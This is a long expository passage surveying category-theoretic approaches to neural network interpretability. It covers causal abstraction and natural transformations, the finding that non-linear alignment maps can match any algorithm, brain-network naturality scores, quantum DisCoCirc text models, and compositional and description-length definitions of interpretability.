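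Suppose a network takes three integers, x, y and z. Its first layer computes h = x + y and passes z along unchanged, and its second layer outputs h + z. The explanation uses only parities, with 0 for even and 1 for odd. It combines the parities of x and y into a variable P using XOR, which returns 1 if its inputs differ and 0 otherwise. It then combines P with the parity of z in the same way to get the parity of the output. A map τ from the network to the explanation sends each number to its parity, so τ(h) should equal P.

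An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be (3, 2, 4) and the source (1, 1, 1). On the source, h is 2. We run the network on the base, where h would be 5, but overwrite h with 2, so the output is 6 instead of 9. In the explanation, P is 0 on the source and the base's z is even, so the predicted output is even, which matches the network's output of 6.

A rival explanation first combines y and z into a variable Q, then brings in x. It also gives the right parity on every ordinary input. If h held Q, however, the same intervention would produce an odd output, because Q is 0 on the source and x is odd on the base. The network instead outputs 6, which is even.

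A network can spread a variable across several neurons. If two neurons hold x + y and x − y, for example, x is half their sum. To change x from 3 to 5 while y stays at 1, we convert the activations (4, 2) into the pair (3, 1), replace the 3 with 5, and convert back to get (6, 4). Geiger and colleagues automated the search for such conversions in a method called distributed alignment search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as using gradient descent to train a reversible "alignment map" from a layer's neurons to an equal number of new coordinates, some of which it assigns to the explanation's variables. The experimenter overwrites those coordinates and maps the result back to neurons. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's answer matches the explanation's.

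Geiger's group allowed only linear alignment maps. This restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts along directions in their activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear.

### The condition as a commuting square

The first step of the example, adding two integers, is enough to show the square:

```
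(3, 2) ────add────▶  5
   │                 │
 parity            parity
   ▼                 ▼
(1, 0) ────XOR────▶  1
```

Both routes from (3, 2) end at 1. The two routes agree for every pair of integers, because the sum is odd exactly when one integer is odd and the other is even.

Now let τ record only whether a number is greater than 1. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both become (no, no), but their sums are 0 and 2, which become "no" and "yes". Any rule along the bottom of the square can give only one answer for (no, no), so it is wrong for at least one of the pairs. Making the rule probabilistic doesn't help. If it answers "yes" a quarter of the time, it is wrong about both pairs, since the network's answer for each is certain. In general, a bottom arrow exists only if τ never merges two inputs whose outputs it keeps distinct.

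As with the absolute-difference network, one functor sends the explanation's diagram to the network and another sends it to the summary, which here consists of parities and XOR. If every rule's square commutes, τ is a natural transformation from the first functor to the second.

Interventions need no separate condition. Overwriting h leaves the part of the diagram that runs from h and z to the output, which has its own square. In the intervention above, (2, 4) goes across to 6 and then down to 0, or down to (0, 0) and then across to 0. If the squares for the individual rules commute, so do the squares for everything built from those rules, including whatever remains after an intervention.

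### Causal models in Markov categories

Causal models usually involve chance, so the categorical papers work in Markov categories. These are monoidal categories in which every object has an arrow that copies it and an arrow that discards it. Running a process and then discarding all of its output must be the same as discarding its input. The main example has finite sets as objects and probability channels as arrows. Copying lets one cause have several effects, and discarding an output corresponds to summing over that variable. A causal model is then a functor that sends each variable in a graph to its set of values and each mechanism to a channel.

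The diagrams show the difference between observing a variable and setting it. Suppose A and B both equal the result of a fair coin flip U. If we see that A is heads, B must be heads too, but if we force A to be heads, B is still heads only half the time. The diagram for observing copies U into two boxes, which compute A and B. To get the diagram for forcing, we delete the box that computes A.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines an abstraction as a functor that embeds the high-level graph's diagrams in those of the low-level graph, together with a natural transformation τ from the low-level model to the high-level one. Every component of τ must be deterministic, meaning that it commutes with copying. The main theorem is that for causal Bayesian networks, which are causal models with a probability channel for each mechanism, this definition holds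 exactly when the two models match under every intervention. This means that after we set a low-level variable to some value, the chance that another variable lands in a given group of values equals the chance that the high-level model assigns to that group. In the parity example, setting h to 2 and setting it to 6 must lead to the same chance of an odd output.

Englberger and Dhami also work out which graphs can summarize a more detailed graph. We can merge two variables, or delete a variable and connect its causes directly to its effects, but we can't delete a variable with two separate effects. If we deleted a switch that controls two lamps, the lamps would appear independent even though they always match. Any conclusions that Judea Pearl's do-calculus (a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from other data) gives for a graph produced by these steps are also valid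 for the detailed graph. Earlier researchers had proved this only for merging.

One of the paper's more useful ideas is that reversing the natural transformation gives a different kind of summary. With τ running upwards, we may merge two values only if they have the same effects, whereas a downward transformation lets us merge values that respond to their causes in the same way. In an example adapted from Beckers and Halpern, 100 people vote on a proposition after a campaign that may run either of two advertisements. Suppose that once we know how many people in a group voted yes, knowing which advertisements ran does not help us work out who they were. Then we can keep only each group's total without losing any information about the campaign's effect.

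Real networks pose a harder problem because they appear to store more concepts than they have neurons, which interpretability researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can store three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart. These directions sum to zero, so the network's state is the same when all three concepts are present at equal strength as when none is. Englberger and Dhami describe such a network as a lax functor. A strict functor of the kind they use sends a combination of variables to exactly the product of their spaces, while a lax functor requires only a map from that product to the combined space, and the map may lose information. In the example, it goes from three dimensions to two. In this framework, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few concepts from a long list, is a search for a natural transformation from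 a lax functor to a strict one.

This is a neat restatement, but it doesn't provide a way to train a better autoencoder. The rewriting also can't always succeed, since in the three-concept example no function of the two neurons can distinguish "all three" from "none". It works only if the concepts rarely occur together, which researchers have to check in the data and the network.

### How many definitions are there?

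Researchers had proposed several definitions of causal abstraction without agreeing on which one to use where. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) expresses many of them as one equation. It starts from compositional models, which Tull and colleagues had already used in their compositional approach to interpretability, and adds a list of queries that a model is meant to answer, such as "What is the output for these inputs if we set this variable?" An abstraction pairs high-level queries with low-level ones. Each pair must satisfy the same square as before, with queries in place of layers, so answering the low-level query and then translating the answer must give the same result as translating the inputs and then answering the high-level query.

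Lorenz and Tull distinguish two kinds of abstraction. A downward abstraction sends each high-level query to a low-level one. For the three-integer network, "set P" goes to "set h", with no value specified. An upward abstraction goes from specific low-level interventions to high-level ones. Several low-level interventions can share a high-level counterpart, as when setting h to 2, 4 or 6 corresponds to setting P to 0. Some low-level interventions have no counterpart. If the network stored x and y in separate neurons, fixing only the first would not settle the parity of their sum. Most definitions in the literature are of the upward kind, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward kind is more fundamental because it concerns the structure of the models before anyone picks values.

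In practice, this unification lets readers check whether two papers on causal abstraction use the term in the same sense. The equation covers abstractions based on interchange interventions, the distributed abstractions that Geiger's group searches for, and counterfactual abstractions. It also applies to models that are not causal, and Lorenz and Tull take first steps towards classical explanations of quantum circuits.

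Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger notion, mechanism-level abstraction. Like an ordinary abstraction, it has to answer the queries correctly, but it also has to match each high-level mechanism with a diagram of low-level mechanisms, and each match must satisfy its own square. This is closer to what interpretability researchers hope for when they say that one part of a network performs one step of an algorithm. Lorenz and Tull prove which groupings of the low-level variables allow it, but leave open how often typical abstractions qualify.

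Englberger and Dhami had earlier presented their definition as the condition that unifies causal abstractions. According to Lorenz and Tull, the definition needs a fix, and the corrected version corresponds to the stronger, mechanism-level notion. If they are right, it captures only one demanding type of causal abstraction.

Both papers build on 2021 work by Rischel and Weichwald on how abstractions compose when they are only approximately correct. This matters because people summarise summaries, and each step can add error. If the probabilities in one summary are off by at most 2 percentage points, and summarising that summary adds at most 3 more, the total error is at most 5. To study such bounds, they used enriched categories, in which the arrows between two objects carry extra structure, such as a distance.

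Otsuka and Saigo had already used natural transformations for causal models in 2022, but they mapped the low-level graph to the high-level one instead of the reverse. Englberger and Dhami show what goes wrong. Suppose A causes B, B causes C, and we want to merge all three into a single variable. With the map in this direction, each variable separately needs a deterministic translation into the merged one, so the value of A alone would have to fix the values of B and C. Lorenz and Tull likewise consider this version better suited to showing that two models are equivalent than to abstraction. (Another line of research joins whole networks of causal models with sheaves.)

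Englberger and Dhami report no experiments, and Lorenz and Tull list no tests on trained networks among their contributions. Their results are unifications and theorems about what a correct explanation would be. Explanations that are correct by these definitions could still be too easy to find.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The square for "greater than 1" failed because we chose the translation τ in advance. Distributed alignment search instead learns the translation from the network's behavior. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, linear or not, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task.

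We can illustrate the proof with the rival explanation, which combines y and z into Q before using x. Suppose this time that the hidden layer has a different state for every input. The alignment map can then translate each state into a value of Q and a label for the input. The state for (3, 2, 4) has Q = 0. If an experimenter changes the 0 to 1 and keeps the label, the rival explanation predicts an even output. No ordinary input produces this combination of Q = 1 and the label for (3, 2, 4). Whoever builds the map can therefore make the prediction come true by assigning the combination to any unused hidden state from which the later layers give an even output.

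Each of the assumptions closes a gap in this procedure:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, so they use up only a tiny part of the space of real-valued activations.
- Every layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations. Otherwise the dictionary could not identify the input.
- From every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
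- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption fails for the original three-integer network. The inputs (3, 2, 4) and (4, 1, 4) both produce h = 5 and z = 4, but Q is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. No dictionary can tell them apart, so the rival explanation is still refuted. This protection against rival explanations may be rare in the models that matter most, because Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights are almost surely injective if we ignore rounding. The third assumption is less secure, since the final layer of a language model can in theory make some outputs unreachable, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this seldom happens.

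A theorem can prove that something exists without showing that a computer can find it, so they also ran experiments. In the first, small three-layer networks received four vectors and had to judge whether the first two and the last two were either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. The networks were almost perfectly accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that first computes both equalities matched the early layers well and the third layer much worse, as Geiger's group had found. With non-linear maps, the match was close to perfect in every layer, so the linear results alone don't show that the information becomes harder to reach with depth. The most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

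The second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to supply the recipient's name in a sentence that introduces two people and then has one give something to the other. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks the answer. Only the two larger models learned the task. With a non-linear map, however, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect match throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps matched well only once the model could do the task.

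These results do not show that causal abstraction has failed. One algorithm in the first experiment, which only copies the first vector before doing the rest of the computation, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the non-linear maps were still too small. When Sutter and colleagues tested the language-model maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low, as would be expected if the maps had memorized the training names. Testing on new kinds of input, and repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network, should therefore expose many spurious matches.

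Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be. Interpretability researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations, and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that linear maps follow a model's real progress more closely than non-linear ones do, but they admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. They advise deciding case by case.

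On one reading, the categorical definitions come close to excluding these matches, because the theorem concerns interventions that copy values from actual runs of the network, whereas naturality requires the square to commute on every point of the activation space. But a researcher can test only samples, and can restrict the space to the states that the tested runs produce. The theorem doesn't settle whether a dictionary could pass the test on every point, and an experiment couldn't settle it either.

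The definitions don't restrict how complex the translation can be. Englberger and Dhami require the components of τ to be deterministic, but looking something up in a dictionary is deterministic. The alignment map is also reversible, so it is an isomorphism in the category of sets and functions. Category theory generally treats isomorphic objects as interchangeable, so it treats a network and its scrambled counterpart as the same object. This is often a strength in pure mathematics, but here it discards how the network's own layers would have to read the information, which is what is in dispute.

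One could fix this by changing the category. If the translations had to be linear, the dictionary would not qualify as an arrow. But the layers are not linear, so the framework would need two classes of arrows, one for computing and a smaller one for translating. Category theory can express such a restriction, but it can't determine which restriction is right, because that depends on how trained networks store information.

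### A square between brains and vision networks

*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) measures how nearly a square of this sort commutes on real data from human brains and networks that classify images. Kamitani looks at changes between pictures, for example from an inanimate object to an animal, whereas such comparisons usually test whether the brain and the network respond alike to the same picture. He predicts how the brain's activity should change and translates that prediction into a change in the network's activations. If the square commutes, the result matches the change predicted directly for the network.

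The brain data were existing fMRI recordings of five people looking at photographs of objects. Kamitani fitted linear maps to responses to 1,200 images and tested them on all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 new images. He compared five regions of the visual system with eight layers in each of three networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16). He needed a reference space outside both brain and network to describe the changes themselves, and he tried three. CLIP-text represents captions of the images, DINOv2 represents visual structure learned without labels, and DreamSim represents people's judgements of which images look alike.

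The naturality violation score is the gap between the results of the two routes, divided by the average gap when the pairs are shuffled. If the routes give (2, 1) and (2, 0), the gap is 1, and if the average gap for shuffled pairs is 2.5, the score is 0.4. Kamitani averages the scores for translating from brain to network and from network to brain. A score of 0 means that the square commutes exactly, and a score of 1 means that the gap is as large as expected by chance.

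He first checked the score on artificial data with five known factors. One model kept only the two position factors, and another kept only size, angle and colour. The score was about 0.02 for the factors a model had kept and 0.57 for those it had lost. A standard measure, canonical correlation, gave both models 0.99.

On the real data, he scored six kinds of change. The last column of this table is for a control in which the brain and the network each got a separately fitted direction for the same concept, without a shared reference space:

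| Kind of change | Average over three reference spaces | DreamSim only | No shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Texture energy | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Spatial frequency | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Luminance | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Curvilinearity | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Real-world size | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

Kamitani emphasises that animacy has the lowest score, but the averages exaggerate its lead. They include combinations that failed his own check of whether a reference space represents a property at all. DINOv2 failed on four of the six properties and CLIP-text on two, while all three spaces passed on animacy. With DreamSim, the only space that passed on everything, texture energy is almost level with animacy. (With CLIP-text, which passed on both, the gap is wider, at 0.40 against 0.51.)

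There is stronger evidence for a second result, that changes in animacy and size match best between higher visual areas and deep layers, while changes in luminance and spatial frequency match best between early visual areas and shallower layers. With DreamSim alone, the scores for animacy and size fall at every step from the first visual area to the highest, and those for luminance and spatial frequency rise at every step. Kamitani fixed his methods on the first person's data before he analysed the other four, and the pattern held for them. None of 10,000 random relabellings of the properties produced as strong a contrast. He acknowledges that four more people from the same dataset are a small replication.

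In the control without a reference space, every score moves much closer to chance. Kamitani takes this to mean that the shared space ensures that the same thing is compared on both sides. That is plausible, but it also makes the result relative to the space the researcher picked. The 2,450 image pairs also provide less evidence than 2,450 independent tests would. Since the fitted maps are linear and each property is a single direction, all the pairs test essentially the same two directions at different lengths. When he replaced the linear maps from the reference space with small non-linear networks for one person and AlexNet, the animacy score moved by up to 0.30 in some cells, though the order of the properties held in the two cells he examined closely.

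Kamitani acknowledges that the working version "drops the functor / natural-transformation status". A functor would have to respect composition, so that changing the first image into the second and then the second into the third has the same effect as changing the first directly into the third. His procedure doesn't enforce this. It keeps only the category-theoretic idea of comparing two routes around a square, but that idea led him to measure something that the usual scores lose by averaging.

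The study reports a finding about trained models, which is rare in this literature, but it does not explain them causally because it did not overwrite activations in the networks or alter activity in the brains. A low score is evidence that the networks and brains change in parallel when the picture changes, but it leaves open whether that change affects how either one identifies the picture.

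## Explanations as maps from a model's structure to human terms

Causal abstraction starts with a trained network and tests whether a proposed explanation fits it. One can also give each part of a model a meaning first and then learn the parameters through training. Language suits this approach because grammar already divides a sentence into parts and determines how they combine.

### From grammar to vectors

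Computational linguists had two ways to describe meaning. Distributional models represent a word by a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. "Cat" and "kitten" get similar lists, but these models don't specify how to combine the lists into the meaning of a sentence. Formal grammars explain how words combine but don't describe what any word means. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) combined the two approaches in a model called DisCoCat, for "distributional compositional categorical".

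The grammar is Lambek's pregroup grammar, which gives every word a type. A noun has type n. A transitive verb such as "chase" has type nʳ s nˡ, meaning that it produces a sentence, s, once it has a noun on each side. The types in "dogs chase cats" are n, nʳ s nˡ and n. An n cancels with an nʳ directly after it, and an nˡ cancels with an n directly after it. Only s remains, so the words form a sentence.

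One can describe DisCoCat as a functor from this grammar to vector spaces. It sends n, nʳ and nˡ to a space of noun vectors and s to a space of sentence meanings. It sends a string of types to the tensor product of their spaces, which has one coordinate for each way of picking one coordinate from each space. It sends each cancellation to the operation of multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

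Suppose nouns have two coordinates, with "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1), and the meaning of a sentence is a single number for how plausible it is. The verb is then a table of four numbers:

```
                 object: dogs    object: cats
subject: dogs        0.3             0.8
subject: cats        0.1             0.2
```

"Dogs chase cats" gets 0.8 and "cats chase dogs" gets 0.1, whereas a model that only added the word vectors would give both sentences the same vector. If the vector for "wolves" is (0.9, 0.1), close to the one for "dogs", then "wolves chase cats" gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, even if the training data contains no example of wolves chasing anything.

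The grammar fixes how the numbers combine, so training only has to set the numbers for each word. But the tables grow quickly. With 100 coordinates for nouns and 100 for sentences, one transitive verb needs a million numbers. Quantum systems also combine by tensor product, which is why Coecke and others have tried running such models on quantum computers. *Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (2026) credits Robin Lorenz and colleagues with the first such experiment at scale, which sorted English sentences into food and IT topics on IBM hardware. *Mu-DisCoCat* (2026) adapted a related model that matches images to captions so that it could run on real quantum devices.

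### Text circuits on a quantum computer

DisCoCat has no way to join sentences into a text. Its successor, DisCoCirc, represents each person or thing in a story as a wire and each verb as a box, so a second sentence adds boxes to the existing wires. In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) tested a quantum version at Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that employs Coecke and other category theorists.

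The stories describe people walking. For example, Bob walks north, Alice walks south, and Bob follows Alice. The model has to determine whether two of the people end up going in the same direction. A functor turns the story's diagram into a quantum circuit with one qubit (the basic unit of quantum memory) per person, plus extra qubits for verbs that involve two people. The circuit measures how well the final state matches "goes in the same direction as" and the opposite statement, and the better match is the answer.

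Duneau and colleagues trained the model in simulation on ordinary computers, using stories with at most eight people. One version of the task had two directions and just under 400 training stories, and the other had four directions and 874. In exact simulations of stories with 9 to 20 people, the two-direction model got every answer right and the four-direction model stayed above 80%. These scores are slightly inflated because the team also used the longer stories to choose which trained model to keep.

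The harder test for the two-direction model was on the company's 20-qubit H1-1 machine. It ran 240 stories with 9 to 20 people and another 129 with 21 to 30, selected because their circuits could fit on the machine. The largest circuit originally needed 108 qubits, but the compiler reused qubits that were no longer needed. Accuracy did not fall significantly as the stories grew, although there were few stories of each length and the margins of error are wide.

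A transformer, an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) and GPT-4 all scored about 50% on the longer stories, which is what guessing would give. The experiment doesn't support the claim in *Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* that this establishes a measurable advantage for quantum compositional models. The two-direction transformer got only about 66% on its own training stories, so it had barely learned the task. The quantum model treated every name as the word "person", while the two trained baselines had to learn 30 names from a small dataset. Duneau and colleagues also built some of the answers into the quantum model, such as that going in the opposite direction of someone means following them and then turning around. They themselves write that no fair direct comparison is possible. They tested GPT-4 in April 2024, so the result also can't be generalized to current language models.

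The experiment also does not show that the task needs a quantum computer, since a short program that tracks everyone's direction would solve it. Laakkonen, Meichanetzidis and Coecke (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing*, proved that answering questions in the quantum model is BQP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a quantum computer can solve efficiently. That result is about the model's circuits in general, and these stories could be much easier. A fairer comparison would give a classical network the same compositional structure. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, sets up such a comparison, using tests of generalisation defined in categorical terms.

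For interpretability, the more valuable part of the Quantinuum study is the team's analysis of the model's internals. Every story uses the same few boxes, so they could examine each box separately and work out how the model would treat any story. In the two-direction model, north and south are nearly opposite states of the qubit, and "turns around" is nearly a half-turn between them. Thirty turns in a row should cancel out but have roughly the effect of one, which implies an error of about 6 degrees per turn. "Follows" moves the first person's state towards the second's and clears the accumulated error, as long as fewer than about 15 turns in a row come before it.

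The four-direction model had merged north with west and south with east. Specifying one of four directions takes two bits, more than the model could reliably keep in a single qubit. It still scored above 80% because few stories ended with the two people at right angles. Adding a quarter-turn to the end of each story lowered its accuracy, and adding "follows" raised it to 100%, as expected if the model had merged these directions.

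This is a finding about a trained model that the accuracy figures alone would not have revealed. The categorical set-up helped because the equations between diagrams gave the team specific properties to check. Applying "follows" twice should give the same result as applying it once, and it roughly does. If Alice turns left and Bob then follows her, the result should be the same as if Bob follows Alice and both then turn left, but in the four-direction model it isn't. However, the model is tiny, and its designers decided what every box was for before training it.

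### Which models are interpretable by structure?

Tull and colleagues generalise from examples like this one by adding an interpretation to a compositional model. An interpretation consists of a list of "human-friendly" terms and two maps from the model to that list. The abstract map labels wires and boxes, so a wire might stand for brightness. The concrete map labels particular values, so 0 on that wire might mean dark and 1 bright. The two maps must agree wherever they overlap, and both may leave parts of the model unlabelled. A model is compositionally interpretable if it has a rich structure and its parts have such labels.

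Rule-based models qualify easily. Tull and colleagues draw one that Cynthia Rudin discusses, which predicts that a released prisoner will be arrested again within two years in any of three cases:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

In the string diagram, the wires carry age, sex and number of priors, and each condition is a box that a person would point to when explaining a prediction. Linear models are also interpretable in this sense, since each weight shows how strongly one input counts, although people usually call them interpretable only when a few weights are nonzero and the rest are zero. Causal models and DisCoCirc are richer examples.

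A standard transformer is not interpretable in this sense because its internal parts come without such labels. Each attention head turns its input into lists of numbers called queries, keys and values, but the architecture doesn't give these lists a meaning. Researchers can add labels later, for instance if they find a head that follows a grammatical relation, and each label brings the transformer closer to being interpretable.

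The most distinctive use that Tull and colleagues make of the labels is the rewrite explanation, which relies on equations that the model satisfies. If turning around twice equals doing nothing, we can delete both turns from a story's diagram and explain the answer using the shorter story. The shorter story is guaranteed to give the same answer only to the extent that the equation holds. In the Quantinuum model, deleting 30 turns would change the answer.

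Category theory plays a limited role in this definition because Tull and colleagues don't define "human-friendly" and don't require the interpretation to be a functor. They find the functorial version appealing, but most models of interest don't come with terms organised well enough to form a category. The step from the model to human concepts is therefore just a consistent labelling. They also leave open how a model could learn such a structure from data.

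### Making the structural and behavioural explanations agree

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this approach to networks that nobody designed to be interpretable. They start from a compositional model, in which a functor F sends each box in the diagram to the function it computes. One map, I_S, explains a box by its place in the structure, and another, I_C, explains a function by its behaviour. The two must agree:

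```
   structure ───────F───────▶ behaviour
        \                       /
        I_S                   I_C
          \                   /
           ▼                 ▼
               human terms
```

The triangle commutes when I_S(f) = I_C(F(f)) for every box f. Suppose someone labels the first layer of the absolute-difference network "finds the larger and the smaller input". The layer computes one-sided differences, so a behavioural map that describes functions correctly will return a different label, and the triangle fails to commute.

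Taken literally, this condition requires any two boxes that compute the same function to have the same explanation. Gauderis and colleagues regard this as protection against misleading labels. But "is this number greater than 20?" means something different on a wire that carries ages than on one that carries counts of prior offences. Tull and colleagues allowed for such cases by making the concrete interpretation depend on the wire, a detail the later definition omits.

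An explanation can satisfy agreement without being informative, for example if it labels every box "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require faithfulness, which means that someone who knows only the label can rebuild the function to within a chosen tolerance ε. The user also chooses how to measure the error, for example on typical inputs only or under interventions as well.

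They argue that rebuilding every part in this way also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the tolerance ε is zero, but with any positive tolerance, errors can build up. In the Quantinuum model, for example, treating the "turns around" box as an exact half-turn is wrong by only about 6 degrees, but over a story with 30 turns the errors add up to about 180 degrees, so the final direction is reversed. Showing that the whole is accurate when each part is within tolerance therefore takes a separate argument about how errors spread through the diagram.

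### Measuring explanations in bits

Many explanations may pass these tests, and Gauderis and colleagues choose between them by length. They use the minimum description length principle from statistics, which prefers the hypothesis that needs the shortest message to state it and correct its mistakes. In their version, the user sets a limit on the mistakes, and the aim is to find the shortest explanation within that limit.

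Nobody can directly measure the length of an explanation in human terms, so they use an upper bound with three parts:

- the bits needed to describe the wiring of the diagram
- the bits needed to describe the function in each box
- the bits needed to describe how a person would interpret those functions

The first two make up the representation complexity, which depends only on the model and the code used to describe it. The third is the interpretation complexity, which depends on the reader.

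To shorten the description, an analyst refines the model by replacing each box with a small diagram of simpler boxes that computes the same thing. Formally, a refinement is a functor R from the old structure to the new one, with F = F′∘R, where F′ gives the functions in the new boxes. The refinement is compressive if it does not increase the representation complexity. Under the parsimony criterion, the refined model is at least as good as the original if representation complexity falls by at least as much as interpretation complexity rises.

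Suppose a black box takes 100 bits to describe and 20 to interpret, and we split it into parts that take 70 bits, including the wiring:

| | Parts and wiring | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Split into fairly clear parts | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Split into obscure parts | 70 | 55 | 125 |

Both splits save 30 bits of representation. The first adds 25 bits of interpretation and improves the explanation, while the second adds 35 and makes it worse.

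Gauderis and colleagues describe a linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. As a single table of 256 weights, the classifier comes to 2,096 bits. Their second version sends 32 of the inputs through a bottleneck of four hidden values, which feeds both an animal head and a colour head. The colour head also receives the other 32 inputs. This version comes to 1,824 bits. If the colour head doesn't use the bottleneck, they can cut that connection, which removes eight weights and one wire and reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

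By the same arithmetic, a further change that they don't consider would also shorten the description. Because the classifier is linear, the bottleneck and the animal head multiply out to a single table of 2 by 32 weights. Describing the classifier as two separate tables, one for animals and one for colours, takes only 1,136 bits. But this description leaves out the bottleneck, so if the network really does pass its animal information through those four values, the shortest description of what it computes doesn't show how it computes it.

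One could prevent this by requiring the new diagram to match the old one box by box, but that rules out mechanisms that are spread over several boxes. Gauderis and colleagues recognise the trade-off and use it to classify existing methods:

| Method | What must match the original | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Studying attention heads | Everything, since it keeps the original parts | Mechanisms that cross heads or share one |
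| Transcoders, which replace a component with one that has few active units | Each component separately | Patterns that span several components |
| Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence an output | The network's overall behaviour | Which original component does what |
| Transformers trained to have few non-zero weights | Nothing | How any existing model works |

This is a helpful unification, since it makes clear what a researcher gives up by moving down the table.

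### What the guarantees amount to

According to the paper's abstract, compression "theoretically guarantees more concise, human-aligned explanations" under the parsimony criterion. But the criterion rearranges the definition of total cost, as the black-box example shows, and compression lowers only the upper bound. An exact refinement doesn't change what the network computes, and the behavioural explanation depends only on that. The arrows of the triangle therefore give the same explanation of the whole network before and after the refinement, as long as the behavioural map covers the whole network. The refinement does shorten the derivation of that explanation from the parts, which may be what an analyst wants but is a more modest benefit than the abstract describes.

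To connect compression with human understanding, Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. Compressing a model then can't make it harder to interpret, so the criterion always holds. But writing such a code requires already knowing which models people find easier. They motivate the proposal with a conjecture called explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to do something well, though they note that their formal results don't assume it. They also cite a theorem that functions a computer can evaluate efficiently break down into a polynomial number of simple parts. This keeps diagrams from growing exponentially, but there can still be millions of parts, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them.

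Most of this approach comes from minimum description length, which supplies the ranking of explanations and the parsimony criterion. Both depend only on two numbers assigned to each model, not on the model's structure. Category theory contributes the requirement that the parts and wiring determine the whole, and the proof of the upper bound uses this requirement. It also makes precise what it means to redraw a model without changing it, and ensures that a refinement of a refinement is itself a refinement. Software engineers rely on much the same facts when they reorganise a program without changing its output.

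Gauderis and colleagues mention adjunctions only in a footnote. They suggest that if explaining a function discards detail, then explaining it and rebuilding a function from the explanation could form an adjoint pair of functors, with the second returning a standard implementation of the explanation. They add that their analysis does not rely on this.

They report no experiments on trained networks and leave the automated search for refinements to future work. The appendices contain the proof of the bound, the comparison of methods, the bit counts for the classifier, and background on diagrams and notation. As evidence that one could optimise these measures at scale, they cite what they describe as early results on tensor networks, which are built from multiplications and additions of arrays and so are easier to take apart algebraically. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*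 (Dooms, Gauderis and others, 2024) is one of the papers they cite.

The framework's biggest gap is that it has no procedure for measuring the interpretation cost. In the black-box example, the result depends on whether that cost is 45 bits or 55. For the classifier, the claim that cutting the connection doesn't make the parts harder to interpret rests on judgment alone. A usable measure would be valuable well beyond this framework. Work on causal abstraction found that a sufficiently complex translation can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. Penalizing long translations would give a principled reason to reject such matches, since a translation with a separate entry for every input is very long.

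### Symmetries instead of bits

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from the same complaint, that existing definitions can't be used to test for interpretability or design for it. They propose defining interpretability by a fixed set of symmetries. A symmetry of a function is a group of transformations that leave its output unchanged. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which also builds interpretability on symmetries, gives the example of the absolute value, which stays the same when the input changes sign.

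Symmetries can distinguish facts about a network from arbitrary choices in how it is written. In the earlier example of a network with one weight per layer, w = 1 with v = 5 computes the same function as w = −1 with v = −5. If an explanation changes when we switch from one pair of weights to the other, the change comes from the arbitrary choice of sign rather than from the function.

Barbiero and colleagues hypothesise that four symmetries are enough to define interpretable models as a subclass of probabilistic models: inference equivariance, information invariance, concept-closure invariance and structural invariance. They also expect these symmetries to unify alignment, interventions and counterfactuals as cases of Bayesian inversion (reasoning back from effects to causes), and to help verify that a system complies with safety standards.

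Gauderis and colleagues reply that strict symmetries are good for designing interpretable models, citing a 2025 paper by Barbiero and others, *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, but hard to apply to a black box that may not obey them. A description length gives every model a score, including the uninterpretable ones, so a researcher can look for improvements. They also claim to recover a counterpart of each symmetry:

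| Symmetry | Proposed counterpart |
|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The interpretation is a functor |
| Information invariance | Minimising representation complexity |
| Concept-closure invariance | Minimising interpretation complexity |
| Structural invariance | Separating structure from behaviour |

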